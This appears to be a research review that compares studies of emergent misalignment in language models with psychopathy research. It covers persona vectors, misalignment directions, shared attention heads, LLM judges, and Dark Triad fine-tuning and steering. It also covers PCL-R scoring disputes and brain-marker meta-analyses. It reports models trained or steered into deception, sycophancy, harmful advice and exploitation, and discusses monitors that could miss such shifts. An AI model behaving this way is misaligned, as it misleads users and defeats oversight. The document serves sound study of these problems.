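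Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) without first making a model misaligned, and called them persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the model to show the trait in one prompt and to do the opposite in another. A judge discards answers that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

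According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The paper proposes that the weights already encode many ways of behaving badly, and that a shift along one persona vector makes all of them accessible. This would explain how a few thousand examples of bad code could affect a model's opinions about dictators.

Persona vectors appear very early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from successive published training snapshots of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They found usable vectors after 0.22 percent of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and vectors from these early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so two directions can have similar effects even when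 their cosine is fairly low.

However, a persona vector may capture more than one trait, and other directions may produce the same trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that these vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. The study also tested adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning so that the weights would shift less toward the trait. This only partially suppressed the trait. When Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait's direction during training, the model learned to express the trait through other directions.

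### Models that misbehave in different ways

If one disposition lay behind all emergent misalignment, models that were equally misaligned overall should misbehave in roughly the same ways. Wang and colleagues' results complicate this idea. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single latent.

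Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets each and measured how much eight behaviors changed, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible, so a score of 1 means the behavior reached its maximum. They also calculated the single misalignment rate that most earlier studies report.

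In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models, both models had the same overall rate. The largest difference between them on any one behavior was typically 0.28, four times what the researchers would expect from their choice of test questions alone. Across all 104 fine-tuned models, the overall rate explained about 60 percent of the variation in the eight behaviors. It explained 79 percent of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28 percent of the variation in deception, the behavior AI developers most need to predict.

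These results are consistent with a shared component alongside substantial variation. They do not rule out a common direction among fine-tunes of the same original model, because many of the pairs compare fine-tunes of different models. Each combination also had only one training run. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any of the 13 datasets, but fine-tuning may have had less effect on it because the method adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

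### Advice and code

Li and colleagues suspected that earlier directions matched because the training datasets looked alike. The widely used medical, financial and sports datasets all pair requests for advice with bad answers, while the insecure code dataset consists of programming tasks. They extracted directions from models trained on both kinds of data, and also rewrote some datasets in the other format while keeping the content. One dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, looks harmless but can also cause emergent misalignment.

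| Original model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

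Directions from data in an advice or chat format were very similar, even when one dataset was about medicine and the other about taste in music. Rewriting the medical content as code made the directions much less similar. The code versions of the datasets also produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from an OLMo model that had been through the medical training and gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. If both models had moved along the same direction, either removal should have lowered the rate.

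The second removal made matters worse, which is harder to explain. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so removing one should have had little effect. The insecure-code direction may contain something that normally restrains the medical model, or removing it may disrupt that layer more generally. Li and colleagues compared this removal with removing the model's own direction rather than a random one, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

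They propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations for the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning shifts activations in similar ways on training and test prompts.

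Li and colleagues also argue that a model with a general evil persona should behave badly at any distance. When they instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was close to zero. But the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in OLMo the instruction produced as strong a relationship with distance as fine-tuning did. The argument against a persona is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence about format.

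*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides independent evidence that format matters. It separated the subject of the training data, such as health or finance, from the task, such as tutoring or writing critiques. Misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks, and was usually strongest when training and testing used the same task.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found separate directions in a related phenomenon. They fine-tuned small models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. The models then applied the same reasoning where it was inappropriate, such as in hiring people. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29–51 percent.

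The researchers did the same for privacy by training models on advice to preserve research data, and for physical safety by training them on descriptions of dangerous acts such as animals leaping from cliffs. The three misalignment directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. Steering with them produced misaligned answers more often than steering with random directions, so each had some causal influence.

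These experiments show that misaligned answers do not always come from a common "evil" direction. They are weaker evidence about emergent misalignment, because the training data were harmless and the bad behavior mostly stayed within one area.

### How a shared format can pass for a shared disposition

A small example shows why a high cosine is difficult to interpret. Suppose a model has three activations per token, and two fine-tuned versions of it have these misalignment directions:

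medical model: (3, 1, 0)

financial model: (3, 0, 1)

Their dot product is 9 and each has a length of √10, so their cosine is 9/10, or 0.9. Suppose the first activation tracks blunt, confident advice. Bad answers from both models are blunter than good ones, so this difference in style becomes part of both directions. Removing the first activation leaves the parts specific to each model, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is zero, so the 0.9 comes entirely from the shared style.

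The first activation could instead track willingness to harm people, and the cosine would be the same. The cosine shows that the directions share a large component, but researchers need other evidence to identify what that component represents.

Removing one model's direction from the other's activations does not fully solve the problem. If the financial model's activations shift by (3, 0, 1), removing the medical direction leaves (0.3, −0.9, 1). This removes 90 percent of the common part but none of the part specific to finance. If the model then behaves better, the common part must contribute to its misbehavior. But it might contribute because the model gives harmful recommendations mainly when writing blunt advice.

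Lesion network mapping has a similar weakness. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that it produces similar maps even from random lesions, because it repeatedly samples the same connection table. Fine-tuned versions of one model also share most of their structure, so if researchers run the same answers through all of them, the directions will tend to agree whatever the fine-tuning did.

Researchers could run a version of the specificity tests that Askham describes on models by extracting directions from versions fine-tuned on good advice in the same format. If a harmless version's direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the misaligned versions' directions, the similarity among the misaligned versions would be little evidence of a direction specific to misalignment.

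Researchers who study models can intervene in ways that neurologists cannot with patients. They can train a harmless counterpart to a misaligned model, block a suspected direction throughout training, or move a component from one misaligned model into another.

### Holding the words constant

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used several of these options. Nadaf started with the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each answer twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, its style and content could not account for the difference in activations.

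Nadaf did this for four domains, including code, and summarized each domain's differences as a subspace, here a set of four directions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style, built the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.80, so high overlap across domains is not specific to personas. The more relevant finding is that about 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

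Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers, and they remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same strength had no such effect.

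Nadaf fixed the subspace before any of this training, so the results can't be explained by choosing a direction to fit models that were already misaligned. They are the best evidence so far that something the model already represents helps the effects of narrow training spread. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior it was being trained on, with its score for that behavior falling from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment.

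The timing of the intervention also mattered. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36 percent of its misaligned answers, so other parts of the model may sustain the behavior once it has formed. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, so targeting a direction involved in misalignment is not always a safe way to correct it.

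In a separate comparison, three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. Their sharing score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. The three advice datasets also share a format, however, which may explain part of that difference. The study leaves open whether training on insecure code produces the same shift. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of the time, no more often than when the same kind of code was presented as teaching material.

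### Three shared attention heads

Models that represent misalignment in the same way could still use different components to produce that representation, so Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

They used 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, to calculate a direction for each model. Next, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward the direction. They tested all 368 heads in the layers before the one where they measured the direction, and kept the five with the largest effect in each model.

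Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If each top five had been drawn at random from the 368 heads, all three models would share at least one head only about once in a thousand attempts. But random draws are a weak baseline, because the three models started from the same weights and the researchers used the same 50 pairs of answers for all of them. Some heads may also have a large influence on nearby layers after almost any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned model would help rule this out.

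The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's five heads with what the same heads would have produced in the original model. The models wrote 16 answers to each of nine new prompts. For comparison, Haseeb and Tahir also replaced ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
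|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In all three models, replacing the selected heads removed more misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets, and it did not make the answers less coherent. In the finance and sports models, it removed roughly three quarters of the misaligned answers. The medical result is less clear, because most misaligned answers remained and replacing random heads accounted for about a third of the improvement. Other components must therefore contribute, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that they have not found a complete circuit.

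The researchers also transplanted the output of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. On average, the transplanted outputs reproduced between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the model's own heads, so the heads are at least partly interchangeable. A similarity between directions could not have shown this. However, all the fixed answers came from the medical model, and the researchers did not test whether transplants change what a model writes freely.

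The study is small, with one original model, one training run per dataset and nine test prompts. Scores on a 30-question mathematics quiz barely fell after the replacements, but such a short quiz would miss many kinds of damage. All three datasets also consist of bad advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found that directions agree.

Fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code would address that last limitation. If replacing the three shared heads also reduced misalignment in the code-trained model, the advice format could not explain why they matter. If replacing them had no effect, the heads would probably be part of a mechanism for giving bad advice, and a monitor built around them could fail to detect a model that had become misaligned in another way.

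## How psychopathy and misalignment are scored

To look for a misalignment direction or a psychopathy network, researchers first need labels for which answers are misaligned and which people are psychopaths. These labels limit what any internal marker can show. A marker trained on many examples may average out random errors in the labels, but researchers cannot confirm this by checking the marker against the same labels. Systematic errors are worse because the marker reproduces them. If the labels partly reflect people's criminal records, a brain marker trained on those labels will too.

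### The 20 items of the PCL-R

An assessor using the PCL-R scores each of its 20 items 0 if it does not apply to the person, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it clearly applies, so totals run from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items fall into two groups, called factors, each with two subgroups, called facets. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, lists them as follows.

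| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–16 points) | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulativeness |
| 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
| 2 (0–20 points) | Lifestyle | Proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, lack of realistic long-term goals |
| 2 | Antisocial | Poor behavioral control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, criminal versatility |

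The other two items, promiscuous sexual behavior and many short marriages, count toward the total but belong to neither factor.

The usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30. *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young violent offenders in Sweden, notes that some researchers have suggested 25 for Europe. Researchers also use 25 when they score a person from files without an interview, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*. A man who scores 27 could therefore count as a psychopath in one study and as a control in another. *Psychopathy, neuroscience, and critical issues* (2025), a guide for lawyers, warns against treating the cutoffs as real boundaries.

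People with the same total can also be very different. Suppose two men each score 30, including the full 4 points for the two items outside the factors. One has all 16 points on Factor 1 and 10 on Factor 2. He is a charming, remorseless liar with a moderate record of trouble. The other has 6 points on Factor 1 and all 20 on Factor 2. He has been impulsive and in trouble since childhood, but he may feel guilty about it. More than 8.5 million combinations of item scores add up to exactly 30, though many must be rare. The differences can affect behavior, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite moral decisions.

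### Whether crime belongs in the score

Skeem and Cooke (2010) argue in *Is Criminal Behavior a Central Component of Psychopathy?* that researchers had begun to confuse the PCL-R with psychopathy itself. They see crime as a possible consequence of psychopathy rather than part of it. If past crimes raise a person's score, it is circular to use the score to explain why that person commits crimes. A callous manipulator who has never been arrested may also score too low. Other critics object that the checklist gives little weight to signs of good adjustment, which some classic descriptions of psychopathy emphasize.

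The article appeared only after years of delay. Jarrett (2010), in *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*, cites reports that lawyers for Robert Hare, who wrote the checklist, had threatened to sue for libel. Hare and his colleague Craig Neumann replied that they had never considered crime essential to psychopathy. They do include antisocial behavior, which is broader than crime and need not be illegal.

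That reply answers part of the objection, but two of the five antisocial items, revocation of conditional release and criminal versatility, require contact with the law or a range of offenses. Factor 2 also predicts misconduct better than Factor 1 does. In two meta-analyses by Glenn Walters, violence in institutions correlated at 0.12 with Factor 1 and 0.22 with Factor 2. An imaging study that selects prisoners by total score may therefore find a marker of a chaotic, impulsive life rather than of callousness.

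### How well assessors agree

Researchers measure agreement between assessors with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of the PCL-R in a Mexican prison, cites a value of 0.87 for research settings. In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, researchers videotaped the interviews, had about a sixth of the prisoners rated twice, and obtained 0.83. Published values for assessments done outside research range from 0.45 to 0.92.

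Agreement is worst when the assessors work for opposing sides in court. Agreement was only 0.39 in American trials over whether to confine sex offenders as "sexually violent predators", according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. The differences in scores consistently favored the side that had hired the expert.

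In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files. They misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others into thinking they were working for the defense. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap between the two sides' scores therefore cannot be due only to lawyers choosing experts who already lean their way.

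### The dispute over death sentences

In some American states, a jury considering a death sentence must decide whether the defendant would be dangerous in future, and prosecutors have used PCL-R scores as evidence. *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (2020), by DeMatteo, Hart, Heilbrun and nine others, concluded that the checklist "cannot and should not" be used to predict serious violence in prison, because its predictions are too inaccurate and assessors disagree too much.

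Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020) defended the checklist in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*. One of them, Hare, receives royalties from its sales. They point out that the critics never specified how accurate an instrument must be, and did not apply the same test to the instruments courts would use instead. Poorly qualified or partisan assessors would distort scores on those instruments too.

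Olver and colleagues also think the checklist predicts better than the critics suggest. In one of the meta-analyses that the critics cite, scores correlated at 0.17 with physical violence in institutions, 0.23 with general aggression and 0.26 with verbal aggression and destruction of property. This kind of correlation is lower for rare outcomes, and physical violence is relatively rare. By Olver and colleagues' most conservative estimate, people who commit physical violence score almost 3 points higher on average than people who do not, which the researchers call a small to medium effect.

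The critics replied in *Death Is Different* (2020), named after the American legal principle that capital cases require an unusually high standard of reliability. Their position is stronger on the narrow question of capital cases. Olver and colleagues' figures imply that scores typically differ from the average by about 8 points. At a reliability of 0.87, the typical error in one person's score would be about 3 points, as large as the difference between violent and nonviolent prisoners. At 0.45, it would be about 6 points. Olver and colleagues themselves do not support basing a categorical prediction on any single instrument, and recommend using the checklist as one of several measures.

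Their defense is more convincing for research, where trained assessors with no stake in the result agree fairly well. But this agreement does not settle the dispute about crime, because assessors can agree perfectly on a score that mixes two different things.

### What unreliable scores do to a correlation

Random errors in two measures make the correlation between them look weaker than it is. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, published the formula for this attenuation in 1904:

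observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. Random error adds to the variation in each measure but not to the variation the two measures share, so the shared part becomes a smaller fraction of the total.

Suppose a brain measure has a true correlation of 0.5 with psychopathy. If the brain measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the psychopathy score a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe:

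0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32

The brain measure now appears to account for 10 percent of the variation in psychopathy instead of 25 percent. A study would need about 76 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this weaker correlation, compared with 29 for the original correlation. Poor measurement may therefore explain some null findings in small studies.

The formula assumes that errors are random and unrelated to each other, and errors that aren't can have the opposite effect. If drug use both raises PCL-R scores and changes the brain, PCL-R scores will correlate with brain measures even if psychopathy itself has no effect on the brain. Better agreement between assessors would strengthen this misleading correlation.

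### Scoring a model's answers

To measure misalignment, researchers usually ask a language model a set of questions and have another language model, called a judge, score the answers. In the scheme Betley and colleagues introduced when they reported emergent misalignment, the judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

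The coherence rating is meant to exclude nonsense, which a damaged model may produce without being misaligned. Li and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore whether an answer is correct, so a clear but completely false answer can score 100 for coherence. For most of their analyses, they instead use an "evilness" scale from 0 for a benign answer to 100 for a clearly evil one.

Cutoffs discard information about models, as they do about people. A model that gives 90 excellent answers, each with an alignment score of 95, and 10 terrible ones, each with a score of 5, has a misalignment rate of 10 percent and an average score of 86. A model that gives 100 answers that all score 31 has a misalignment rate of zero, despite its much lower average. The rate also leaves out hostile answers that fail the coherence test, and it does not distinguish a threat from bad advice.

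The most serious omission is competent deception. A judge given only a question and an answer cannot detect a polite, plausible lie if it lacks the facts to check it. This may partly explain why Domingues and colleagues found that the overall misalignment rate is such a weak indicator of deception.

Li and colleagues checked their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by scoring 200 answers themselves. Their scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at about 0.60. On another 1,000 answers, GPT-5.4's scores agreed about as well with those of two other judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that their judge is reliable.

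That is generous by the standards applied to the PCL-R. If the humans and the judge measured the same thing equally well, a correlation of 0.60 would imply a reliability of about 0.60 for each. A probe with a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.8 with misalignment would then correlate with the judge's scores at only 0.59. We would also need to know how well two people agree on the same answers to tell whether the low correlation comes from the judge or the task. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

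Averaging many scores reduces random error. Li and colleagues' main analysis averages scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces the random error to less than a quarter of that in a single score. Averaging does not remove consistent errors, such as the judge scoring bluntness as malice.

The answers are also unstable. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. They collected 30 answers to each version and averaged the evilness scores. In four fine-tuned models, the average score varied by 52 to 74 points across versions of a question, even though the additions hardly changed its meaning. Asking a few questions in one wording is therefore a poor basis for attributing a disposition to a model.

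### Questionnaires as training data

Lulla and colleagues tried to give models traits that psychologists already measure in people, the Dark Triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation). Before training any models, they recruited 318 people online to establish what the traits look like in humans. The participants completed the 27-item Short Dark Triad and an empathy questionnaire, played games that measured risk-taking and lying, and judged 20 moral dilemmas.

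The researchers then tested how well everything else they had measured predicted each trait in the 277 people who had finished all the tasks. The predictions accounted for 54 percent of the variation in psychopathy and 26 percent in Machiavellianism. For narcissism, they were slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. People high in Machiavellianism were more willing to accept harm for a greater good. Low emotional empathy, being male and being younger predicted higher psychopathy. None of the games or dilemmas improved that prediction, so the study's "behavioral profile" of psychopathy is mostly one questionnaire predicting another.

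Lulla and colleagues turned older personality questionnaires into training data for the models. Each example paired a statement, such as "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught", with a reply that strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, whichever gave the higher score for the trait. There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, though OpenAI's usage policies excluded 20 of the psychopathy statements for its models. The researchers also combined the three sets into a fourth, and made a "light" version of each of the four with the opposite answers. They trained seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, on each of the eight sets separately, which produced 56 trained models.

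They tested each one five times on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data, and on the empathy questionnaire, the dilemmas and the lying task. Some dilemmas involved harm for a greater good, and others involved harm that no such benefit justified.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
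| Narcissism (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Understanding others' emotions (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Accepts unjustified harm | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Honest when it helps others, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

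Fine-tuning on thirty-six short answers was enough to more than double a model's acceptance of unjustified harm. The light versions scored lower than the original models on all three traits, so fine-tuning could move the scores in either direction. It affected lying and honesty less than it affected the questionnaire scores.

The training was much less specific to each trait than the names suggest. Models trained on psychopathy scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy, and they scored lower on psychopathy than models trained on Machiavellianism did. All three kinds of model accepted harm for a greater good about equally often. Lulla and colleagues emphasize that the narcissistic models lied most and understood emotions best, as in their human data, but narcissism is the trait that the human data failed to predict.

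The procedure also made generalization easier. The training data included a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, that described it as "trained to simulate personality profiles for psychological study" and told it to behave accordingly. In almost every test, as in training, the models gave numerical or two-way answers to short descriptions. Li and colleagues' work suggests that misalignment spreads most easily between tasks with similar formats. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models had become worse at following instructions and had limited general use. Nobody has shown that such a model would cheat on real tasks.

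### Steering the same traits

In a follow-up, *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 instead of changing its weights. They had it respond to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, then used a sparse autoencoder to find which dictionary entries differed most between the two sets of responses. Replies limited to "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree" produced no useful contrast, so they had the model explain its views in two or three sentences.

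They steered with the top three entries, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they chose another three by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". They also tested the unsteered model after instructing it to be deeply Machiavellian. Besides the earlier tests, they used 12 new scenarios about exploitation, aggression and similar behavior.

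| Condition | Dark Triad questionnaire (1–5) | New scenarios (1–5) | Accepts unjustified harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Entries found by contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% |
| Entries found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% |
| Machiavellian instruction | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that entries chosen by label change only the model's self-reports, while entries found through contrast also change its behavior. The results on the new scenarios support this, but those on the dilemmas do not, because steering with either kind of entry more than doubled the acceptance of unjustified harm. Steering in the opposite direction also raised acceptance, to 40 percent, so this measure may respond to almost any disturbance.

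Berg and Lulla report a standardized difference of 10.62 on the new scenarios. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but the score changed by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. The standardized figure is so large because it divides this change by the variation between runs, and five runs of one model vary far less than different people do. On the same questionnaire, callous enjoyment of suffering lowers the "affective dissonance" score in the fine-tuning study but raises it in the steering study.

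The researchers' most striking claim is that exploitation and deception are separate in the model, because steering raised exploitation but left deception unchanged. But the lying task may not measure deception in this model. The Machiavellian instruction had no effect on that task either, although it pushed the other scores close to their maximum. When the researchers let the model explain its choices, it gave strategic reasons even when both options gave it the same payoff.

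The scenarios provide better evidence. Two of them involved deception, such as hiding a car's defect from a buyer, and steering changed neither answer. The instruction must have changed those answers, since the average could not otherwise have reached 4.83. But the steered model was more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue and to take credit for a team's work, which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation and grandiosity. It also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Most people would call at least some of this deception, so the separation depends partly on how the researchers sorted the items.

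### Similar profiles and similar causes

Lulla and colleagues suggest that similar profiles in people and models may point to shared mechanisms. This inference is much weaker for language models than it would be for two unrelated animal species that had never encountered each other, because the human writing that models learn from almost certainly includes the questionnaires and many studies that used them. Similarly, a psychology student could fill in the Short Dark Triad as a narcissist would, but the answers would not be evidence about the student's amygdala.

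In the steering study, a model produced much of the profile from knowledge alone. An instruction of a few sentences raised the questionnaire score more than steering did, without any edit to the weights or activations. In its self-reports, the instructed model also combined a good understanding of other people's emotions with little concern for them, a pattern psychologists associate with the Dark Triad. Fine-tuning may work in much the same way, by making the model act as a familiar type of character.

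Even among people, a profile can be misleading about causes. EVR and a lifelong psychopath may both score high on irresponsibility, EVR because of an operation and the psychopath for reasons that probably date from childhood.

The profile could still be useful without a common mechanism. If a high Machiavellianism score predicted that a model would cheat in unfamiliar tasks, developers would want to know the score regardless of what produced it. Researchers would need to show that the score predicts cheating in tasks that do not resemble a questionnaire, just as Olver and colleagues defend the PCL-R by what it predicts about prisoners.

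An invented trait would help to separate the effects of knowledge from those of mechanism. Researchers could write documents about people with a fictional personality type who agree with certain odd statements and, for no obvious reason, also repay debts late and distrust musicians. They could train a model on the documents, then fine-tune it only on agreement with the odd statements. If the model began to express distrust of musicians, training on descriptions of a profile would be enough to reproduce it, and the models' resemblance to humans in the Dark Triad experiments would need no deeper explanation.

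## The search for a brain marker of psychopathy

Lesion studies made it plausible that people with psychopathy have a faulty amygdala or prefrontal cortex. Since about 2000, researchers have tested this idea by scanning people with high and low PCL-R scores. Most of their statistical tests found no significant difference, but few review articles mentioned this. Interpretability researchers, who also search a huge number of internal measurements for a few that track a disposition, could make similar mistakes.

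### The first scans

The psychologist James Blair theorized that psychopathy arises because the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) fail to link a person's actions with their good or bad outcomes. Kent Kiehl, a neuroscientist who scans prisoners, proposed a fault in a wider set of regions that includes the insula and the cingulate cortex.

The first experiments were small. In 2005 Niels Birbaumer and colleagues scanned ten men with psychopathy and ten healthy men while they looked at faces, some of which signaled that painful pressure would follow. The faces that signaled pain came to activate the amygdala and several frontal regions in the healthy men but not in the men with psychopathy. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, list other early findings that fitted the theory. People with psychopathy showed less amygdala activity than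 others when they viewed emotional faces or made moral judgments, and some studies found that they had a smaller amygdala.

There was contrary evidence from the start. Frank Schneider and colleagues had run a similar experiment with 24 men in 2000 and reported more amygdala activity in the antisocial group.

### Pooled results that contradict each other

When studies are small and disagree, researchers often pool them in a meta-analysis. For brain scans, they usually collect the coordinates of the points where each study found its largest differences. They then test whether these points cluster more than randomly scattered points would.

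Poeppl, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *A view behind the mask of sanity*, found that psychopathy was associated with less activity in the right amygdala, as the theory predicted. Deming and Koenigs (2020) expected the same result when they pooled 460 coordinates from 25 studies. They drew a 10-millimeter-radius sphere around each coordinate, gave larger studies more weight, and compared the overlap with 5,000 simulations. Instead, they found that psychopathy was associated with more activity in the right amygdala. The two analyses also had opposite results for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), the upper part of the frontal lobes' inner surface. None of the 2018 findings reappeared in the 2020 analysis.

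Deming and Koenigs attribute the conflict partly to differences in method. In the earlier analysis, a few studies that reported many coordinates could strongly influence the result. That analysis also combined results for psychopathy as a whole with results for particular groups of traits. But the later analysis left out 68 studies that had examined only regions chosen in advance, often the amygdala. This was reasonable, since a study that looks only at the amygdala cannot report a difference anywhere else, but it removed many of the studies that tested the amygdala theory most directly.

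Neither analysis could show how often researchers had looked for a difference and found none. Coordinates can cluster in a region even if most studies found nothing there. In 2022, Deming, Heilicher and Koenigs therefore counted all the results for the amygdala, including null findings. At least 76.5 percent of the relationships they examined between psychopathy and the amygdala's activity or volume were null. Among studies of adults, small ones reported reduced amygdala activity more often than large ones did, although we would expect large studies to detect a real reduction more often.

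### 1,573 tests of the medial frontal cortex

*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) made a similar count for the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The researchers preregistered the review, publishing their plan before they carried it out. Across 101 studies of adults, they counted every test of whether psychopathy was related to the activity or structure of the vmPFC, the dmPFC or the anterior cingulate cortex. Of the 1,573 tests, 85.4 percent were null.

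The 1,322 tests of activity break down as follows.

| Region | Tests | Null | Less activity with psychopathy | More activity with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | 455 | 406 | 34 | 15 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 434 | 361 | 45 | 28 |
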